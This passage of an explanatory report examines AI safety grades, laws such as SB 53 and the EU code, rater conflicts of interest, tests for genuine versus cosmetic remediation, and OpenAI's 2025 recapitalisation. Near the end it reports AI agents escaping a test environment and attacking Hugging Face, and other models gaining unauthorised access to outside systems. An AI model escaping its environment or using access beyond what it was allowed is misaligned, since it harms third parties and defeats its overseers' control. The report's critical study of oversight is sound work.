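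The index's creators are also describing their own influence here, and the timing is another reason for some caution. In June 2023, four months before the index appeared, the European Parliament voted to make developers publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. The index therefore didn't start the effort, though it may have affected the details of the final law.

Safety frameworks now have more legal force than transparency scores do. The SaferAI study *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules in the EU and California. New York has since passed a similar law.

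| Law | What developers must do | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Companies that sign the code must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission gained the power to fine in August 2026 |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish a framework that also covers models they use internally | $1 million per violation |
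| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large developers must publish a framework and report serious incidents | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Signing the EU code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. The code calls for outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with some exceptions. SB 53 only requires large developers to say how much outside evaluators were involved, so a company can comply by reporting that it used none.

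The American fines are small for the biggest developers. At its third-quarter 2026 revenue, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The EU's percentage fine is a more serious threat.

SB 53 also gives developers a reason to promise less, because they can be fined for violating their own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks between 8% and 34%, and one of their main complaints was that companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions like pausing development. If a company replaced that wording with a firm threshold, SaferAI would probably raise its score, but California's attorney general would have more to enforce, so the company's lawyers might reasonably advise against the change. The EU code reduces this problem by setting criteria that a framework has to meet.

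These laws still help raters, because a company that must publish its framework can no longer hide a weak one. Stelling and colleagues also found that a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so regulators could require much more using only practices that some companies already follow.

Two California bills from 2025 dealt more directly with private assessors. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have had a partial defence in lawsuits over harm from their models. That would have made a private body's judgement worth a lot of money, much as financial regulation did for credit ratings. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors register with a state agency and that people have a way to report them for misconduct.

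### Grades, audits and credit ratings compared

Mandatory audits vary with the law that requires them, so the middle column describes the usual arrangement in other industries.

| | Voluntary safety grade | Mandatory audit | Credit rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The rater, often from donations or university funds | Usually the company | Usually the company |
| What the assessor can see | Public material and anything the company volunteers | Internal records and staff, as far as the law allows | Public accounts and confidential information from the company |
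| What a bad result costs | Bad publicity | Fines, compulsory repairs or the loss of a licence | Higher interest and fewer lenders |
| Who can appeal | The company can complain to the rater | The company, usually to a regulator or court | The company can ask the agency to reconsider |

Rating agencies with private access to a company can still lack important information. KBRA didn't receive figures for Anthropic's free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, so its analysts used assumptions and a risk score instead of the full financial model they would normally build.

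In all three systems, it is mainly the rated company that can appeal. Stanford's researchers, for example, sent companies their 2023 transparency scores so they could rebut them before publication. Appeals correct scores that are unfairly low, but a company has no reason to report one that is too high. Employees and customers might report those scores if raters asked them.

### When the rated company pays

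A rating agency paid by the companies it rates has a reason to please them. Investors originally paid for credit ratings, but Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970 and S&P followed in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P made the change. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. Once S&P also charged them, its ratings rose, which eliminated the difference.

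Companies can also benefit without any agency bending its judgement, if they can choose which rating to use. Suppose a company deserves a BB+ and three honest agencies each make an independent error. Each is equally likely to rate it one notch too low, correctly, or one notch too high, which would be investment grade. The chance that at least one of them gives it an investment-grade rating is

1 − (2/3)³ = 19/27, or about 70%.

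If lenders require two such ratings, as Anthropic's banks do, the chance drops to about 26% (7/27). The same arithmetic would apply to a law like SB 813 if a developer could try several certifiers and needed approval from only one.

FLI and SaferAI don't depend on fees from the developers they grade, which is an advantage, but a rater can have other interests. FLI organised the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, and its index gives companies credit for endorsing that statement. A developer could therefore lose marks for disagreeing with FLI about policy.

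Making audits compulsory doesn't remove the conflict of interest if companies still choose and pay their auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo and three other economists tested an alternative on industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Under the normal system, auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants they audited then reduced their pollution. A government that required AI audits could copy this by collecting a fee from every developer and choosing the auditors itself.

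## How to tell genuine remediation from cosmetic or finance-driven change

Independent teams measured the pollution from the plants in Gujarat, so Duflo and her colleagues could tell that the plants had become cleaner. Nobody can measure an AI developer's safety practices so directly. A company's change after a bad grade may be genuine remediation, which reduces the fault that the rater meant to measure. It may be cosmetic, improving the score or the appearance while the fault remains. Or it may be a finance-driven restructuring, a reorganisation mainly to raise cash, cut debt or satisfy investors.

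An outsider can ask eight questions to tell genuine remediation from cosmetic or finance-driven change. Researchers have used questions similar to four of them on other companies. The other four are inferences from the evidence on how companies respond to ratings. Applying any of the eight to AI developers is new, and nobody has checked how often they lead to the wrong conclusion.

| Question | Closest precedent |
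|---|---|
| Did the change follow the grade, or was it already under way? | Bongaerts and Schlingemann's placebo test |
| Did practices that the rater doesn't score improve too? | The study of surgery report cards, which also followed patients who never had surgery |
| Did the company fix its gravest fault or its cheapest one? | None |
| What did the change cost? | None |
| Can executives override it? | None |
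| Did it survive commercial pressure? | None |
| Did independent tests or incident records improve? | The repeat audit of facial analysis products |
| Did it also raise cash or satisfy investors? | Bongaerts and Schlingemann's tests of motive |

### Timing and unscored practices

Many of a developer's safety changes are publicly dated, so an outsider can count those made in the year before a grade as well as the year after. Companies date their safety frameworks, and web archives often keep copies of replaced policies.

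The earlier count matters because some companies revise their documents regularly. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) lists versions of Google DeepMind's framework from February and September 2025, seven months apart. A company that kept to that schedule would have about a 43% chance (3/7) of publishing a revision in the three months after any given grade, even if nobody there had read the grade.

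Comparing dates can also miss a real response. FLI sends out its survey months before it publishes the grades, so a company that wrote a whistleblowing policy because FLI asked about one could have done so before the grade came out. Counting from when the company first learned what the rater was looking for is safer, but that may be years earlier if the rater reuses its indicators.

A company that only wants a better grade has little reason to improve anything the rater ignores, so an outsider should check practices the rating leaves out. For FLI's index, the obvious ones are staffing and internal budgets. Public evidence on these is patchy and consists mostly of job advertisements, accounts by former staff, court documents and, once a company offers shares to the public, its prospectus. The outsider should choose which practices to check before looking, because a few out of dozens will always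 have improved.

This test can underrate a company that had one serious fault, fixed it and rightly left everything else alone. It can also overrate a company that is growing fast. If a developer doubles its safety staff while its whole workforce triples, a safety team that made up 6% of employees now makes up 4%.

### Severity and cost

Raters' published comments let an outsider rank a company's faults before the company responds. In their study of twelve safety frameworks, Stelling and colleagues gave a reason and a suggested improvement for each of 780 scores. An outsider could note the most serious faults and check a year later which ones the company has addressed. If it has addressed only those it could fix by editing a document, the change is probably cosmetic.

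People disagree about which faults are most serious, and the worst may have no known fix. Stelling and colleagues found that companies mostly described open research questions when they should have named safeguards against losing control of a model. A company that pays for research on those questions may be doing more than one that publishes a confident plan. Cheap fixes can also be genuine, like the wire-cutting change that reduced one firm's copper emissions.

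Sacrifice is a useful sign of genuine remediation because companies seldom give up much for appearances. A developer might delay a release, pause a training run, or move staff and computing power from products to safety. Outsiders usually hear about these changes from the company itself, which may describe a delay as caution when the product wasn't ready. Sworn testimony is more reliable but rare. This test also undervalues reforms that require little sacrifice. A company can release its former staff from a non-disparagement agreement in an afternoon, and that may reveal more faults than an expensive new team would.

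### Vetoes and commercial pressure

A safeguard that the chief executive can waive lasts only as long as the chief executive wants to keep it. Evidence of who can waive safeguards is in safety frameworks, company charters and board rules, but many of these are vague about who has the final say. In Stelling and colleagues' study, the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

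Even a clearly worded veto is hard to interpret if nobody has used it, because people may not have needed to or may not have dared. One documented use against the wishes of the people selling the product would be better evidence than the veto's wording.

Outsiders can tell whether a reform survives commercial pressure only after a rival's launch, a lost contract or a share offering. Until then, they can look for clauses that would let the company weaken the reform. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen developers with published frameworks consider the risk of their own models relative to competitors' models. Such a company could relax its safeguards if a rival had released a similar model with weaker ones.

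Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed the company to loosen its safeguards only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. The October 2024 version allowed it to do so if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. Google DeepMind moved partly in the other direction in September 2025, when it removed a line that had made its safeguards depend on what other developers did.

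The companies have a reasonable argument for these clauses. If a dangerous model is already available elsewhere, one developer's extra safeguards may not prevent much harm. OpenAI also promises to acknowledge any such change publicly and to stay more protective than the rival. Williams and colleagues reply that a company can rarely see a rival's safeguards well enough to judge them, and that some harms, such as bad health advice, grow as more people use poorly protected models. So a company may relax its safeguards through an honest mistake, or keep them only because it never faced pressure to relax them.

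### Outside results and money

Independent results are the best evidence, because a company can't improve them by rewriting a policy. Researchers can repeat a published test on a company's next model, and many lawsuits and incident reports are public. But incident counts can mislead. If a company's recorded incidents rise from 10 to 15 while use of its models triples, its rate of incidents has halved. A company that starts to report its own incidents will look worse than one that hides them. A new model may also do better on an old test only because it is more capable.

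To find out whether a company made a change for financial reasons, an outsider can look in funding terms, prospectuses and press reports for evidence that investors made it a condition of their money, and for any other reason the company had to make it. Timing is less useful, because the largest developers raise money so often that almost any reform will fall close to a funding round. A change that investors demanded may still be a genuine repair, since investors sometimes want one.

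### Promises and published evidence

Sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, including to test models for dangerous abilities and protect model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues turns these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores each company using evidence it had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

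The average company met just over half of the 30 indicators. OpenAI met the most, with 25 (83%), and Apple the fewest, with four (13%). Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17% according to the study's abstract. The results section gives 22.9%, but the company scores reported there are too low to produce that average.

Some high scores took no effort. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they don't make models that produce either. All sixteen got credit for joining a forum for sharing information, because they belonged to a consortium set up by the US government. Only seven got credit for a forum that shares information about risks. Only Google and Inflection could point to evidence on the harder question of whether a company gives its trust and safety team real resources or authority, and OpenAI, the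 top scorer, could not.

Wang and colleagues also gave a company credit for a good step when another of its actions undercut it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although they note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The study by Wang and colleagues can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because it has no scores from before companies signed. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better. Some companies may also have kept commitments without publishing the evidence, and only the commitment on public reporting included a promise to publish.

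Stelling and colleagues' study is even less direct evidence of what companies do, since it scores only what they wrote in their safety frameworks. Its most useful result is that the median score was 18%, while a company could reach 54% by adopting its peers' best practices.

The gap was widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions about risk and who checks those decisions. The best existing practices would score 75% there, while the median company scored 20%. For analysing and evaluating risks, the figures were 39% and 17%. Governance also needs the least new science, because other industries already have risk officers and internal auditors. If a developer's framework still provides for neither after several bad grades, the most likely reason is that the developer is unwilling to add them.

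But a company could also reach 54% by copying its rivals' sentences. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a written commitment may not reflect what a company does. They found that some companies had weakened commitments without clearly explaining why. If companies published a log of each change and the reason for it, outsiders could more easily tell a retreat from a sensible revision.

### The limits of a sample of eight

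An outsider might hope to avoid these judgements by comparing downgraded companies with the rest. FLI graded eight companies in both of its last two editions, and four of them got a lower letter grade. Suppose someone counts how many safety practices each company improves over the following year. There are

8! / (4! × 4!) = 70

ways to choose four companies out of eight. A permutation test goes through all 70 and finds the share in which the chosen four improved at least as much, compared with the other four, as the downgraded companies did. That share is the one-sided p-value. The table shows three invented results.

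| Practices improved by each downgraded company | By each of the others | Groupings at least as extreme | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 6, 5, 4 | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1 of 70 | 0.014 |
| 7, 6, 5, 3 | 4, 2, 1, 0 | 2 of 70 | 0.029 |
| 7, 6, 5, 2 | 4, 3, 1, 0 | 4 of 70 | 0.057 |

In the top row, every downgraded company improved more than every other company, and the p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014. This is the lowest possible p-value, because the real grouping always counts as one of the 70 groupings. If the downgraded companies had improved 100 practices each and the others none, the p-value would still be 0.014. In the bottom row, the downgraded companies improved five practices on average and the others two, but the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level.

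Testing several outcomes raises the risk of a chance finding. With eight unrelated outcomes, there is about an 11% chance that at least one would show a perfect pattern by luck. The standard correction divides the 0.05 significance threshold by the number of outcomes, which gives about 0.006. No result from these eight companies could meet that threshold.

The calculation also assumes that any four of the eight companies were equally likely to be downgraded, which is doubtful. In the winter edition, OpenAI's score was only 0.01 above the cutoff for its letter grade, while Anthropic's was 0.37 above. xAI then stopped answering the survey, which made a lower grade more likely. If the companies that raters tend to downgrade would have changed more or less than the others anyway, even a p-value of 0.014 wouldn't show that the downgrades caused the difference. The comparison would also miss any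 effect that spread to the four companies that weren't downgraded. Adding more editions would help less than it seems, because they would mostly cover the same companies.

### OpenAI's recapitalisation

With so few companies, a close look at one change may be more informative. OpenAI's reorganisation of October 2025 is unusually well documented because two state attorneys general reviewed it and published their conditions. OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a business that must consider interests besides those of its shareholders. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the corporation. The foundation received a stake of about 26%, worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

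OpenAI reorganised mainly for financial reasons. Investors had put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a more traditional for-profit business, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*. SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment two months after the reorganisation.

No safety grade prompted OpenAI's recapitalization plan. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Rob Bonta said that his office had been investigating for a year and a half. The investigation therefore began in about spring 2024, before SaferAI or FLI had graded any developer. FLI had also raised OpenAI's grade three months before the deal.

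The states gave their consent partly in exchange for the safety conditions. OpenAI accepted them in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and Delaware set similar ones.

| Condition | What it added |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it | Little, because the committee already had this power |
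| On safety and security, the corporation's directors may consider only its mission and not shareholders' financial interests | Protection against a pressure that comes with ordinary shareholders |
| Within a year, a second director must sit only on the nonprofit's board | A partial remedy for the overlap between the nonprofit's board and the new corporation's |
| OpenAI must publish a yearly report on its mission, be available for regular meetings with the attorney general's office and give 21 days' notice of major changes in control | New outside oversight |

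The recapitalisation was a finance-driven restructuring with safety conditions attached. Most of these conditions limit the damage the reorganisation could have done to safety, and only the outside oversight clearly goes further.

The case for the deal is that OpenAI could raise the money it wanted while the nonprofit kept its veto over releases. The Foundation also became very rich. In March 2026 it committed to spending at least $1 billion over the next year and put an OpenAI co-founder in charge of its AI safety work, according to CNA's *OpenAI's nonprofit arm names leaders, plans to spend at least $1 billion*. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* reports that Page Hedley, a former employee who helped organise opposition to the plan, saw two "silver linings" in it: the committee's power to halt releases and the rule that directors consider only the mission when they decide on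 safety.

Some evidence suggests that the veto works. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and had met no resistance. His testimony appears in a compliance review by Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring. The coalition points out that OpenAI hasn't disclosed when or why the committee made these requests, so they may have come before the deal.

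Critics doubt that the nonprofit is independent enough to use its powers when it matters. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called its control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Kolter's testimony suggests that word is too strong, but nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the corporation's board, according to the critical *OpenAI Report Card*. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee, whose members are all part-time, has its own staff.

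OpenAI met the requirement for a second independent director in September 2026, weeks before the deadline, by appointing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. California's memorandum refers to "at least one current" nonprofit director, which could mean an existing director had to leave the corporation's board. But the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) calls for only two directors who aren't on both boards, and even the *OpenAI Report Card* counts the appointment as compliance. Christiano wrote in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that outsiders should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

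Critics also point out that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing. The change matters less than it seems to, because the memorandum preserves the mission as stated in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, not as worded in the tax filing.

OpenAI's later conduct gives more reason for concern, because it seems to have promised less in the safety framework that California can enforce. It published this second framework in May 2026 to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's code. According to Not For Private Gain, the new framework is weaker than OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI commits to working with outside evaluators in the older one, but in the new one it says only that it "may solicit and obtain input".

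The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking even the weaker promises, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. The group said that for three model releases, OpenAI hadn't published the risk levels the new framework requires. OpenAI denies breaking the law. It says the older framework is still the basis of its approach, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*.

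In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping them "was not required". The attack happened during internal testing, so the committee's veto over releases would not have prevented it. The committee is also supposed to oversee how OpenAI develops models, but it isn't publicly known whether anyone told it about the earlier warnings. Models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, so OpenAI's new corporate structure can't fully explain these incidents.

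On 16 November 2026 Bonta, who had accepted the deal a year earlier, sued the Foundation and the corporation. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models without proper oversight even though it knew they were dangerous. No court has ruled on these claims. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and says it is strengthening its controls.

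The same day, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. California had announced its investigation of the attack by early September, so the programme could be a response to the attack, the investigation or both. The programme will be stronger evidence of genuine remediation if the assessors publish findings that embarrass OpenAI, or if OpenAI holds back a profitable model because of what they find.
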